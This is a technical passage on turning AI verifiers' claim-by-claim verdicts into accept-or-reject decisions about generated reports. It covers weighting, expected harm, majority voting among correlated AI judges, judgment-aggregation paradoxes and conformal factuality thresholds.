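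If errors were independent, then with an average of 12 claims per report, only 0.842¹², or 13%, of reports would have every claim fully supported. That predicts 17 or 18 flawed reports, more than the 14 that the analysts corrected. The two figures measure different things, though. While 38 claims fell short of full support, only 23 of the analysts' 29 corrections concerned a claim or its citation. The other six added important matters that the report had left out.

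Comparing the corrections themselves is fairer. If 29 corrections were spread at random over 20 reports, 15 or 16 reports would have at least one. The observed number, 14, is close to that, but 20 reports are too few to show whether errors cluster. If only the ten unsupported claims were counted and spread the same way, about eight reports, or two in five, would contain at least one, although only one claim in 24 is unsupported.

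No rule for combining verdicts can count the nine omissions the analysts found, because an omitted claim has no verdict. The analysts, who work with the fund, did not rate how serious each correction was, so "needed a correction" may cover anything from a broken link to a misleading account of a company's finances.

A chart in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), titled *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses with at least one major wrong claim, so the second rate takes seriousness into account. The chart also gives the number of correct claims per response, so readers can estimate how many responses would contain any error if errors were independent.

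| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major wrong claim | Responses with any wrong claim, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 29% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 66% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 70% |

The last two columns differ so much because many errors are minor, and probably also because errors are concentrated in a few bad responses. The published rates don't show how much each cause contributes. The two rates can also rank models differently, since o3 has a slightly lower rate of wrong claims than GPT-4o but a slightly higher rate of responses with a major error. The gaps are small, but a user choosing between the two models would have to decide which rate mattered.

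No fixed factor converts the share of wrong claims into the share of responses with a major error. According to Aigazine, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported 0.8% wrong claims for GPT-5.2 Thinking and a major error in 5.8% of responses, about seven times the claim rate. For GPT-5 Thinking it reported 1.1% and 7.3%, where the earlier card had 4.5% and 4.8%. The claim rate fell and the response rate rose for what is nominally the same model, which suggests that the measurement changed. Both rates also depend heavily on the grader, and OpenAI used a language model with web access to look for errors.

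OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, still reports both rates, now on deliberately difficult prompts, including medical, legal and financial questions. It counts responses with any factual error, not only a major one. The response-level rate is the relevant one for deciding whether to rely on a whole answer, but it applies only to answers of similar length. The responses in the 2025 chart had about eight claims each. Even if only 0.8% of claims were wrong, a 40-claim report would have a 27% chance of containing at least one error, assuming errors were independent.

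Claims within one document are rarely independent. Huang and colleagues tested their verifier on 621 claims from 15 research reports, and they estimated the uncertainty of their results by resampling whole reports, because claims in the same report are correlated. Their data contain 15 cases for estimating how often a report fails.

### Weights for importance and severity

A plain share treats the year of a trial and the dose of a drug alike. The obvious remedy is to give claim *i* a weight *w*ᵢ and calculate

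weighted share = (total weight of the claims that pass) / (total weight of all claims).

Huang and colleagues rate claims on an importance scale that could supply the weights. Removing a level 5, or "backbone", claim would break the report's main conclusion. Level 4 claims directly support a backbone claim, level 3 claims give secondary evidence, and level 2 claims are minor context. Level 1 is for irrelevant statements and errors made in splitting the text into claims. The researchers use the scale to choose which claims to check, not to calculate a score. In their example, 40% of the checks go to level 5, 35% to level 4, 20% to level 3 and 5% to level 2.

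Suppose the clinic uses the levels as weights. The report's 40 claims include 4 at level 5, 6 at level 4, 10 at level 3, 12 at level 2 and 8 at level 1, for a total weight of 106. If the verifier flags one backbone claim (level 5) and nothing else, the weighted share is 101/106, or 95.3%, compared with a plain share of 97.5%. The report still passes a 90% threshold even though one of its four backbone claims is in doubt.

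A single flag can make the report fail at that bar only if the flagged claim carries more than a tenth of the total weight. Each of the four backbone claims would need a weight above 14 instead of 5. At most nine claims in any report can each carry more than a tenth of the total. For those claims, the weighted score works like the weakest-link rule, so a single false alarm is enough to fail the report.

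Importance depends on a claim's place in the argument, while severity is how wrong the claim is. A dose that is off by 1% and one that is off by a factor of ten can be equally important, but the second error is more severe. Translators have long graded errors by severity. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for assessing translations, an annotator marks each error as minor, major or critical, and a common scheme assigns 1, 5 and 25 penalty points respectively. The score is the total adjusted for the length of the text. On points alone, a leaflet with one critical error scores better than one with 26 minor errors, even if the critical error is a missing "not" in a safety warning. Some users of MQM therefore fail any text that contains a critical error, whatever its total.

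*ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026) uses a similar arrangement for AI agents. A language model reads the task, writes roughly five criteria and gives each a weight. A model then scores every step of the agent's run on each criterion from 1 to 5. In Ding's example, a run scores 5 for searching, 5 for extracting information and 1 for reasoning. Its weighted score is 3.8, which passes the threshold of 3.5 even though the reasoning failed. Ding therefore also sets a minimum score for each criterion. On web tasks, these minimums raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.75 to 0.79.

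Ding also argues that no overall bar can prevent a high score from masking a failed criterion, but a high enough bar can when scores have a maximum. The example implies a weight of 0.3 on reasoning, so a run that scores below 3 for reasoning can't reach 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3, or 4.4. A bar of 4.4 would exclude every such run, but it would also exclude a run that scored 4 on everything, which the separate minimums would allow.

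AdaRubric has a second set of weights, which Ding calls "confidence", but they measure how relevant a step is to a criterion, not how sure the verifier is of its score. It can be reasonable to give a step less influence because it is less relevant. But uncertainty about an important claim should make the user more worried, and a scheme that gives uncertain verdicts less weight has the opposite effect.

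### Adding up the expected harm

A better way to use uncertainty is to multiply it by the stakes. Let *B* be the benefit of acting on a wholly true report rather than not acting. Let *h*ᵢ be how much worse the outcome is if claim *i* is false, counting both the benefit lost and the damage done. Let *q*ᵢ be the probability that claim *i* is false, given its verdict.

1. If harms add up, acting on the report yields *B* minus the harms of all the claims that are false.
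2. Claim *i* causes harm *h*ᵢ with probability *q*ᵢ and no harm otherwise, so its expected harm is *q*ᵢ*h*ᵢ.
3. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the expected harm of the whole report is *q*₁*h*₁ + *q*₂*h*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*h*ₙ.
4. Acting is better than not acting when this sum is less than *B*.

The third step holds whether or not the claims are independent, so the rule doesn't need the independence assumption used when multiplying probabilities. If all the risk comes from one claim, the rule reduces to Bańka and Chudziak's, with *B* equal to their gain *V* and *h* equal to *V* + *L*.

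The rule can go wrong at the first step. If two false claims would each lead to the same death, the sum counts that death twice, which makes the rule too cautious. If two errors are harmless separately but dangerous together, such as an overstated safe dose and an understated time for the drug to leave the body, the sum is too low.

To see how the rule differs from a share of supported claims, suppose the clinic gains 100 by switching drugs. The decision to switch depends on four of the 40 claims. If one of those four is false, the clinic loses that gain and a further 900, so the harm is 1,000. If one of the other 36 is false, the harm is 1. As before, a claim has a 5% chance of being false before it is checked, a 1.1% chance if it passes and a 46% chance if it is flagged.

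| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | Six, all on details | One, on the claim that the drug is safe with patients' other medicine |
| Share of claims that pass | 85% | 97.5% |
| Decision with at most four flags | Reject | Accept |
| Expected harm | 47 | 490 |
| Decision by expected harm (benefit 100) | Accept | Reject |

The two rules give different results for both reports. In report A, nearly all the expected harm comes from the small remaining doubt about the four load-bearing claims, and the six flags add less than 3 to the total. In report B, the single flag adds 457.

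The case for accepting Report A is weaker than it looks. Six flags are more than the 3.5 the clinic should expect, and may mean the author was careless throughout. If the clinic concludes that 11% of the claims were false before checking, instead of 5%, the expected harm exceeds 100 and the clinic should reject the report. It should also reject the report if the author was deceptive and chose falsehoods that the verifier misses 60% of the time. The chance that a load-bearing claim is false after passing then rises from 1.1% to 3.2%, and the four load-bearing claims alone contribute 129 to the expected harm.

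The rule therefore needs accurate probabilities, which verifiers' scores often don't provide. Bouchard and colleagues found that most of their claim scores ranked claims usefully by risk but rarely came within ten percentage points, on average, of the actual share of true claims. An error of ten points on each of the four load-bearing claims would change the expected harm by 400. A user is better off measuring how often claims with a given verdict turn out false than reading a verifier's score as a probability.

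### Who sets the weights

Suppose someone mistakenly labels the drug-interaction claim in report B as background and gives it a harm of 1 instead of 1,000. The verifier still correctly flags the claim, but the calculated expected harm falls from 490 to 34, so the clinic accepts the report.

The author of the report should therefore have no say in the weights, directly or indirectly. This is hard to ensure because the author controls the usual signs of importance. Huang and colleagues note that backbone claims often appear in the title, abstract or conclusion and come up several times. A model that judges importance from emphasis might put a decisive falsehood at level 2 if the author stated it only once, among the background. At level 1, it would get no checks under their example allocation.

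Fixing the weights before anyone sees the output removes some of this influence. Ding's system writes its criteria from the task description and reuses them for every run of that type of task. In Tang and Carson's study, the fund's investment committee agrees on the weights its system uses to score companies, with the most weight on the founders. Weights chosen in advance can't be adjusted to suit one document, but they can still produce scores that are too high. The fund's system limits a company's score in each of four categories, such as finances and customer demand, if no outside source supports the company's account. An early-stage company with no outside support in any of the four can still score 85 out of 100.

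Weights set in advance also apply to categories of claims, and the dangerous claim may fit none of them. Someone who understands the decision has to read each claim and ask whether they would still act if it were false. The answer depends on the patients and the drug, so the author's choice of emphasis affects it less.

A rough estimate of the harm is enough. In report B, the other 39 claims contribute about 33 to the expected harm, so the flagged claim can add 67 before the total reaches the benefit of 100. With a 46% chance of being false, it adds more than that if its harm when false exceeds about 146. The clinic only has to decide whether the harm from a dangerous interaction would be more than about one and a half times the benefit of the cheaper drug.

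## Majority voting among verifiers and among claims

A majority vote needs no weights or estimates of harm, so it is a tempting default. When applied to the claims in a single report, it is a share rule with a threshold of one half. In the running example, the clinic would accept any report in which at least 21 of the 40 claims pass.

A wholly true report would fail only if the verifier raised 20 or more false alarms, which practically never happens. But a report with one false claim, or even ten, would also practically always pass. A report in which half the claims are false would pass about 90% of the time. The rule rejects a report more often than it accepts it only when at least 24 of the 40 claims are false.

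It fails because passes on some claims can't outvote a flag on another.

### Several verdicts on one claim

A majority does make sense when several verifiers judge the same claim. The French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument in 1785. His jury theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The question has two possible answers, one of which is correct.
2. Every judge has the same probability *p* of choosing the correct answer, and *p* is above one half.
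3. The judges are independent, so one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

For an odd number of judges *n*, the probability that the majority is correct is then

Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*), for *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*.

The theorem states that this probability increases with *n* and approaches 1. The judges' verdicts are like repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. With enough verdicts, the share that are correct settles near *p*, which is more than half.

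If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, all three are right with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five such judges the majority is right 94.2% of the time, and with nine, 98.0%.

### Voting before the weakest-link rule

A user can let several verifiers vote on each claim and accept the report only if every claim wins a majority. Verifiers have different error rates on true and false claims, so the two cases need separate calculations. With three independent verifiers, at least two must wrongly flag a true claim for the vote to reject it, so the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.73%. The miss rate on false claims falls from 20% to 10.4%.

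| Independent verifiers voting on each claim | Wholly true report rejected | Report with one lie accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 25% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 2.0% |

Using three verifiers instead of one makes the rule accept more reports that contain a lie, even though three verifiers catch more lies. This happens because a false alarm on a true claim can lead the rule to reject a report whose lie went unnoticed, and three verifiers raise fewer false alarms. Such rejections fall from 17.3% to 2.6% of reports with one lie, and this drop is larger than the improvement in catching the lie.

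The user is still better off. Starting from even odds, a rejection now lowers the probability that the report is entirely true to about 22%, instead of 47%. An acceptance raises it to just over 90%, instead of 83%, which is high enough for the clinic.

### Judges that err together

These gains depend on the third assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that judges who never communicate can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence, concepts and methods. AI verifiers may also share training data.

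The finding of two effective votes that Gupta and Joshi cite comes from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Kohli gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators chose. Kohli then measured φ, the average correlation between two models' errors, and converted it into an effective number of independent judges:

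*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)φ)

With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, this gives the equivalent of about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind raises the number toward 1/φ, about 2.6, so no panel of them would match three independent judges.

The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model (71.8%). A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of these errors may reflect ambiguous sentences on which people also disagree. But on a test with definite answers, in which models chose the better of two responses, the effective number of independent judges was still only 2.0, and the best single model beat the majority by 2.8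 points.

Newer models are more accurate but no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on similar pairs of responses. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. On a second set of pairs, which concerned safety, the majority vote was right 68.0% of the time, below the models' average of 71%.

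Using judges from different companies hardly helped, since frontier models from different providers were about as correlated (0.42) as models from the same one (0.40). Mixing strong models with weak ones helped more. Adding five small open models to six frontier ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The larger panel was still less accurate than the three-model panel, because weak judges add new mistakes as well as new evidence. Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number measures how much information the votes carry and doesn't predict how accurate their majority will be.

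Sampling one model repeatedly produces the least useful kind of panel. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 accept-or-reject votes from 28 models on four tasks, including fact-checking. Three samples from the same model were so alike that their majority vote was barely better than a single sample. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between samples from one model. Some agent evaluations take a vote over three samples of one judge, which reduces random variation but doesn't correct the mistakes the judge makes consistently.

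Li and Hai also worked out the best that a very large panel can do. In their model, each verdict depends on a hidden score with two parts, one common to all judges and one particular to each. Voting cancels the particular part but not the common one. If ρ is the correlation between hidden scores, the error rate of an unlimited panel is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *p* is again the accuracy of one judge. The average ρ between open models of different families was about 0.58 on items the judges should accept and 0.60 on items they should reject. (Correlations between hidden scores run higher than correlations between the errors themselves, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Kohli's.) Putting them into the running example gives the following results.

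| Verifiers voting on each claim | False alarms | Misses | Wholly true report rejected | Report with one lie accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 20% | 87% | 2.7% |
| Three, independent | 0.7% | 10.4% | 25% | 7.8% |
| Three, correlated | 3.0% | 17.0% | 71% | 5.1% |
| Unlimited number, correlated | 1.5% | 13.9% | 46% | 7.6% |

An unlimited panel of correlated verifiers does worse than three independent ones. Its acceptance raises the probability of correctness from 50% to only 88%, so the clinic could not reach 90% by adding verifiers. The calculation still assumes that errors on different claims are independent.

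Whether a majority vote helps depends on the panel. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models answered 84.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Voting did help in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), where three classifiers built on one model, each with different examples or context, labelled speakers at council meetings. Their majority was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single classifier, because 24–30% of each classifier's errors were ones that neither of the others made.

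When errors are correlated, unanimity is the most misleading signal. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in twenty million questions. With an error correlation of 0.2, all 14 are wrong about once in 2,000 questions, and with a correlation of 0.5, about once in 66.

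### When the author picks the question

Condorcet's second assumption also fails for some claims. People who judge well in general can be wrong more often than right about a particular kind of case, such as one where a lying witness seems honest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between this assumption and independence. Judges look independent only once the analysis holds fixed everything that influences them all, including the lying witness, but they are then no longer likely to be right. Adding judges therefore can't make the majority more reliable than the evidence they share.

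A deceptive author is in the same position as that witness. Suppose the author chooses a falsehood that each verifier catches only 40% of the time. A majority of three independent verifiers catches it 35% of the time, and a majority of nine catches it 27% of the time, because the theorem implies that adding verifiers makes the majority less accurate when each is right less than half the time. Under the weakest-link rule, a single verifier would accept a report containing this lie 8% of the time, mostly because it would wrongly flag true claims in the report. With nine verifiers voting on each claim, the rule would accept the report 73% of the time.

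The measured correlation between judges' votes may not reveal when a shared bias is causing errors. Hossain and colleagues relabelled part of their data so that the wrong response was often one that a biased group of judges already favoured. The correlation between votes fell, and the apparent number of independent judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0. Yet 21% of the decisions on which at least three quarters of the judges agreed were now wrong. A user who wants to know how a panel handles falsehoods chosen to match its biases has to test it on falsehoods of that kind.

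### Voting on premises or on the conclusion

A panel can vote on each claim or on the report's conclusion, and the two votes can give different results even if every judge reasons perfectly. Suppose the clinic should switch drugs only if the cheaper drug works equally well and is safe with the patients' other medicine. Three judges answer as follows.

| | Works equally well? | Safe in combination? | Switch? |
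|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Voting on each premise leads to switching, but voting on the conclusion leads to staying with the old drug. Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges, and philosophers call the general version the discursive dilemma. *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes* (Porello, 2017) uses the US Supreme Court case *Arizona v. Fulminante* as an example. The court had to decide whether a confession was coerced and whether it affected the trial's outcome. A majority of the judges accepted each premise, but a majority did not accept the conclusion that followed from them.

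List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majorities. They asked for a voting procedure that meets three conditions:

- It works for any combination of judges' opinions, provided each judge is consistent.
- It treats all judges alike.
- It treats all statements alike, so the same pattern of votes always produces the same result.

They also required the group, like each judge, to decide every question, never contradict itself, and accept whatever follows from what it has accepted. No procedure can meet all of their requirements once the agenda contains two premises and their conjunction.

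For three judges, the table proves it. Exactly two judges support each of the statements "it works equally well", "it is safe in combination" and "it is not both", so a procedure that treats judges alike and statements alike must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction, and so is rejecting them, because that commits the group to saying that the drug doesn't work equally well and isn't safe in combination, but also that it is both.

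Every way to avoid inconsistent majority verdicts requires giving something up. List and Pettit discuss encouraging the judges' views to converge, letting one judge decide, and giving some statements priority over others, for example by voting on the premises and deducing the conclusion. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, shows that majority voting on every statement gives consistent results when each logical link involves at most two statements. "If the trial included pensioners, it included adults" meets this condition, but an argument from two premises to a conclusion links three statements.

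Fairness to the members is part of the case for List and Pettit's conditions in a court or committee. The clinic doesn't owe its verifiers an equal say, so it can choose whichever procedure makes fewer serious mistakes.

For long reports, voting on each claim rejects far fewer sound reports than voting on the whole report. If three independent verifiers each apply the weakest-link rule to all 40 claims and then vote on the whole report, they reject 95% of wholly true reports and accept 0.2% of those with one lie. If they vote claim by claim, they reject 25% of wholly true reports and accept 7.8% of those with one lie. A single false alarm spoils a verifier's vote on the whole report, but in a claim-by-claim vote the other two verifiers can overrule it. The two votes can therefore conflict, and adding verifiers makes this worse. Each verifier would accept only 13% of wholly true reports, so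 a large panel would pass every claim in such a report but reject the report as a whole. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (Liu and Xia, 2021) gives general conditions under which such conflicts disappear or persist as a panel grows.

Voting on each claim also shows the user which claim failed. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2014) defines a procedure in which the panel votes only on the conclusion. This leaves the premises undecided, so the panel gives no reasons for its verdict.

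The case for voting on the conclusion starts from Porello's observation that the premise-based procedure may rely on an inference that only a minority of the judges made. This is harmless if the premises settle the conclusion. But if the report omits the dangerous drug interaction, every listed claim can pass, while a model asked directly whether the switch is safe might identify the interaction. These overall verdicts can also be wrong, since a majority can still accept a misleading narrative.

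List and Pettit assume that each judge is consistent, but a model may pass every claim in a report and still reject the conclusion. This inconsistency is useful to the clinic because it suggests that something is missing or that the claims don't establish the conclusion. The clinic can ask the verifiers about both the claims and the conclusion, and have a person look at the report when the answers conflict.

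A user who doesn't trust every verifier has another reason to look at both. Judge 1 opposes the switch and can block it under premise-based voting by falsely answering "no" to the first question as well. Endriss and colleagues proved that finding such a manipulation is computationally hard in general, but it is easy with three judges and two premises.

### Weighing the verifiers

If verifiers differ in quality, a plain majority wastes information. The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush derived the best rule for independent voters in 1982, and the engineers Zeineddine Chair and Pramod Varshney derived it for networks of sensors in 1986. For one claim it works like this:

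1. Start with the odds that the claim is false. If one claim in twenty is false, they are 1 to 19.
2. Suppose a verifier catches a share *c* of false claims and flags a share *f* of true ones. Its flag multiplies the odds by *c*/*f*, and its pass multiplies them by (1 − *c*)/(1 − *f*).
3. Because the verifiers are independent, multiply the factors together or, equivalently, add their logarithms, known as log-likelihood ratios.
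4. Reject the claim if the final odds exceed the cost of wrongly rejecting it divided by the cost of wrongly accepting it.

In the running example, a flag multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.05, or 16, and a pass multiplies them by 0.2/0.95, or 0.21. Two flags and a pass make the claim 74% likely to be false. One flag and two passes make it 3.6% likely, slightly less than before anyone checked.

When a verifier has the same accuracy *p* on true and false claims, its vote has the weight log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A verifier with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.2, and one with 60% gets 0.4. If one verifier with 90% accuracy and two with 60% vote, the weighted result should always follow the strong one, and it is right 90% of the time. A plain majority would be right only 79% of the time.

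The fourth step can matter more than the weights. Li and Hai chose the number of approvals a panel should require from the costs of the two errors. This cut their measure of loss by 13% compared with a plain majority, and by 16% when they also allowed for correlation. Weights alone raised the accuracy of Kohli's nine judges only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Adding logarithms also counts shared evidence more than once. If two verifiers are copies of each other, their two flags multiply the odds by 256 instead of the correct 16.

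The sum goes wrong in a different way when the verdicts are about different claims. With natural logarithms, each pass adds −1.56 and each flag adds +2.77, so 39 passes and one flag total −58. That looks like overwhelming evidence for the report, although the flagged claim is 46% likely to be false. The sum compares only two possibilities, that all 40 claims are true and that all 40 are false. It would be correct for 40 figures copied from one table that is either entirely right or entirely wrong.

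To compare a wholly true report with one that contains a single lie in an unknown place, the user should average the 40 factors instead of multiplying them. With *F* flags, the odds that the report contains the lie change by a factor of

(16*F* + 0.21 × (40 − *F*)) / 40.

Finding no flags multiplies the odds by 0.21, finding two multiplies them by 1, and finding four multiplies them by 1.8. Two flags, the average for a wholly true report, therefore leave the odds unchanged.

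If the user knows that any lie must be in one of the four load-bearing claims, the average covers only those four. One flag among them multiplies the odds by about 4.2, and flags on the other 36 claims don't change the odds.

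## Setting acceptance thresholds with an error guarantee

The calculations so far assume that the verifier's error rates are known and that its errors are independent. A user who has past outputs with every claim checked can set a threshold without either assumption. The method comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that uses past cases to attach an error rate to any model's predictions.

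Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) applied conformal prediction to individual claims in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. The user chooses an error level α and deletes the claims that score below the threshold for that level. The probability that every remaining claim is supported is then at least 1 − α.

### From 19 checked reports to a threshold

The procedure has five steps, given here in the simple form used by Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*:

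1. Collect *n* past outputs and label every claim in them as supported or unsupported.
2. Have the verifier score every claim, with higher scores for claims it considers more reliable.
3. For each past output, record the highest score of any unsupported claim, and call it *V*. If an output has no unsupported claims, set *V* to minus infinity.
4. Sort the *n* values of *V* from lowest to highest. The threshold is the value in position *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
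5. Score the claims in the new output and delete those that don't score above the threshold.

Suppose the clinic has 19 checked reports and chooses an error level of 10%. Then *k* is 20 × 0.9, or 18, so the threshold is the second-highest of the 19 values. If the sorted list ends with 0.78, 0.86 and 0.93, the threshold is 0.86.

The clinic can't calculate *V* for the new report because nobody has labelled its claims. But if the report comes from the same source as the other 19, its *V* is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. In 18 of those places, *V* is below 0.86 and the clinic deletes every unsupported claim, so the probability of deleting them all is 18/20, or 90%.

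The argument requires only that the 20 reports be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Claims within a report can depend on one another in any way, because each report contributes a single number. The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities. If no two values of *V* are equal, the true rate is also at most 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1), here 95%, so the threshold isn't far stricter than necessary.

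The number of checked reports limits how low the guaranteed error level can be. With 19 reports, the lowest is 1/20, or 5%. A user who wants 1% needs at least 99 reports. With fewer, the position in step 4 is beyond the end of the list, and the only safe choice is to delete everything.

The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 19 reports that the clinic might have collected. For any one set, there is a 42% chance that the true rate is below 90%, and an 8% chance that it is below 80%. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 labelled outputs into halves, set the threshold on one half and tested it on the other. The measured rate had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across these splits.

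A verifier that returns only passes and flags is of little use here. If one claim in twenty is false, the verifier in the running example passes at least one false claim in 33% of 40-claim reports. That is far more than the 10% allowed, so a pass would not be a high enough score and the clinic would have to delete every claim. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that asking a language model for a numerical score worked better than asking for a yes or no, and that averaging five answers helped further.

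### Trimming instead of rejecting

When the weakest-link rule would reject a whole report, conformal factuality removes claims until the user can accept the rest. A longer report gives unsupported claims more chances to score highly, which raises the threshold, so the user loses more claims. Under the weakest-link rule, greater length leads to more false rejections instead.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. They scored each claim by how often it appeared in five other answers to the same prompt. For biographies, the method removed roughly half the claims, and the share of answers with no unsupported claims rose from about 25% to about 80%. For questions typed into Google, it removed a quarter of the claims, and the share rose by about 15 percentage points. For mathematics problems, the share rose by a similar amount, though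 the method removed only about a tenth of the claims.

The guarantee would hold even if the verifier's scores were random, but almost every claim would be removed. A better verifier lets the user keep more of the output. The verifier need not be large. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a small model trained to judge whether a text supports a statement did as well as large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

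After some claims are filtered out of a report, the rest may all be true and still not answer the question. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) notes that filtering often leaves answers incomplete or unhelpful, and that using a language model to fill the gaps risks adding new fabrications. It instead proposes sampling whole answers from those in which the model has high confidence.

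The clinic therefore still needs a rule for acting on the claims that remain. It could switch drugs only if all four load-bearing claims survive, and otherwise reject the report. It could also calculate *V* from load-bearing claims alone, so that a doubtful date in an old report doesn't raise the threshold. The guarantee would then cover only those claims, and someone would have to identify them in every past report as well as in the new one.

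### All kept claims true, or few of them false

Some methods offer a guarantee about the share of kept claims that are false, which is weaker than a guarantee that every kept claim is true. Statisticians make the same distinction when they test many hypotheses at once. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), which tests thousands of passages to see whether a language model has memorised them, defines the two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive. The false discovery rate is the expected share of positives that are false. In a trimmed report, a false positive is an unsupported claim that the user keeps.

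Suppose the clinic trims ten reports and keeps 40 claims in each.

| False claims among those kept | Family-wise error rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four in one report, none in the other nine | 10% | 1% |
| Forty in one report, none in the other nine | 10% | 10% |
| Four in every report | 100% | 10% |

The share of false claims in a report is zero if none are false and at most one otherwise. The average share (the false discovery rate) therefore can't exceed the probability that a report contains a false claim (the family-wise rate). Mohri and Hashimoto's method limits the family-wise rate to α, so it also limits the false discovery rate to α. Limiting the false discovery rate to α does not guarantee the same limit on the family-wise rate, as the last row of the table illustrates.

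*IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) limits the false discovery rate for models that describe images. It asks the same model whether each of its claims is true, and uses the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the score. The threshold can't be set by picking a value from a sorted list, because a stricter threshold can raise the share of kept claims that are false. If one of ten kept claims is false, deleting a true one raises the share from 10% to about 11%.

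They instead measure the average share of false claims at every candidate threshold on 400 labelled examples and add a margin of about 5.4 percentage points for sampling error. Choosing among as many as 20,000 thresholds requires another 7 points under the Bonferroni correction, so a nominal limit of 10% becomes a guarantee of 17%, with 90% confidence. Across nine combinations of model and task, the actual share of false claims ranged from 0.3% to 7.5%. The method deleted every claim in 0% to 78% of the answers, and these empty answers count as having no errors.

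Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, lose fewer claims by starting from the strictest threshold and loosening it until the average share of false claims, with an allowance for the unseen case, would exceed the limit. On medical questions, this kept the false discovery rate within the limit and retained at least as many true claims as the approach with safety margins, often many more. The guaranteed bound is the chosen limit plus an extra term, which is small if the share of false claims changes smoothly with the threshold and no single example moves the threshold far.

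A 10% limit on the false discovery rate would allow an average of four false claims among 40. That may be acceptable for looking up single facts, but the clinic needs the family-wise guarantee, at least for the claims its decisions depend on.

Mohri and Hashimoto also describe a compromise that guarantees, with probability 1 − α, that at least a chosen fraction of the kept claims are true. They found that it kept few additional claims.

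### Claims that rely on other claims

Deleting claims one at a time works for a biography, where a birthplace doesn't depend on a job title. In an argument, it can remove a premise and leave the conclusion that depends on it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a solution that finds two expressions for the slope of a line and then sets them equal. Mohri and Hashimoto's method deleted one of the expressions but kept the step that used it.

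Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, coherent factuality. Each remaining claim must follow from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. To meet it, they change the trimming:

1. A language model lists the earlier claims on which each claim relies. Drawn as arrows between claims, these links form a graph.
2. For any threshold, the program deletes the claims that score too low, and then every claim that relies directly or indirectly on a deleted one.
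3. For each labelled solution, the researchers find the point at which loosening the threshold first lets in a wrong or unsupported step.
4. They sort these points and choose a threshold from them as before.

Applying the original method and then removing the stranded claims also produces coherent solutions, but it deletes more than necessary because its threshold doesn't account for the second round of deletions.

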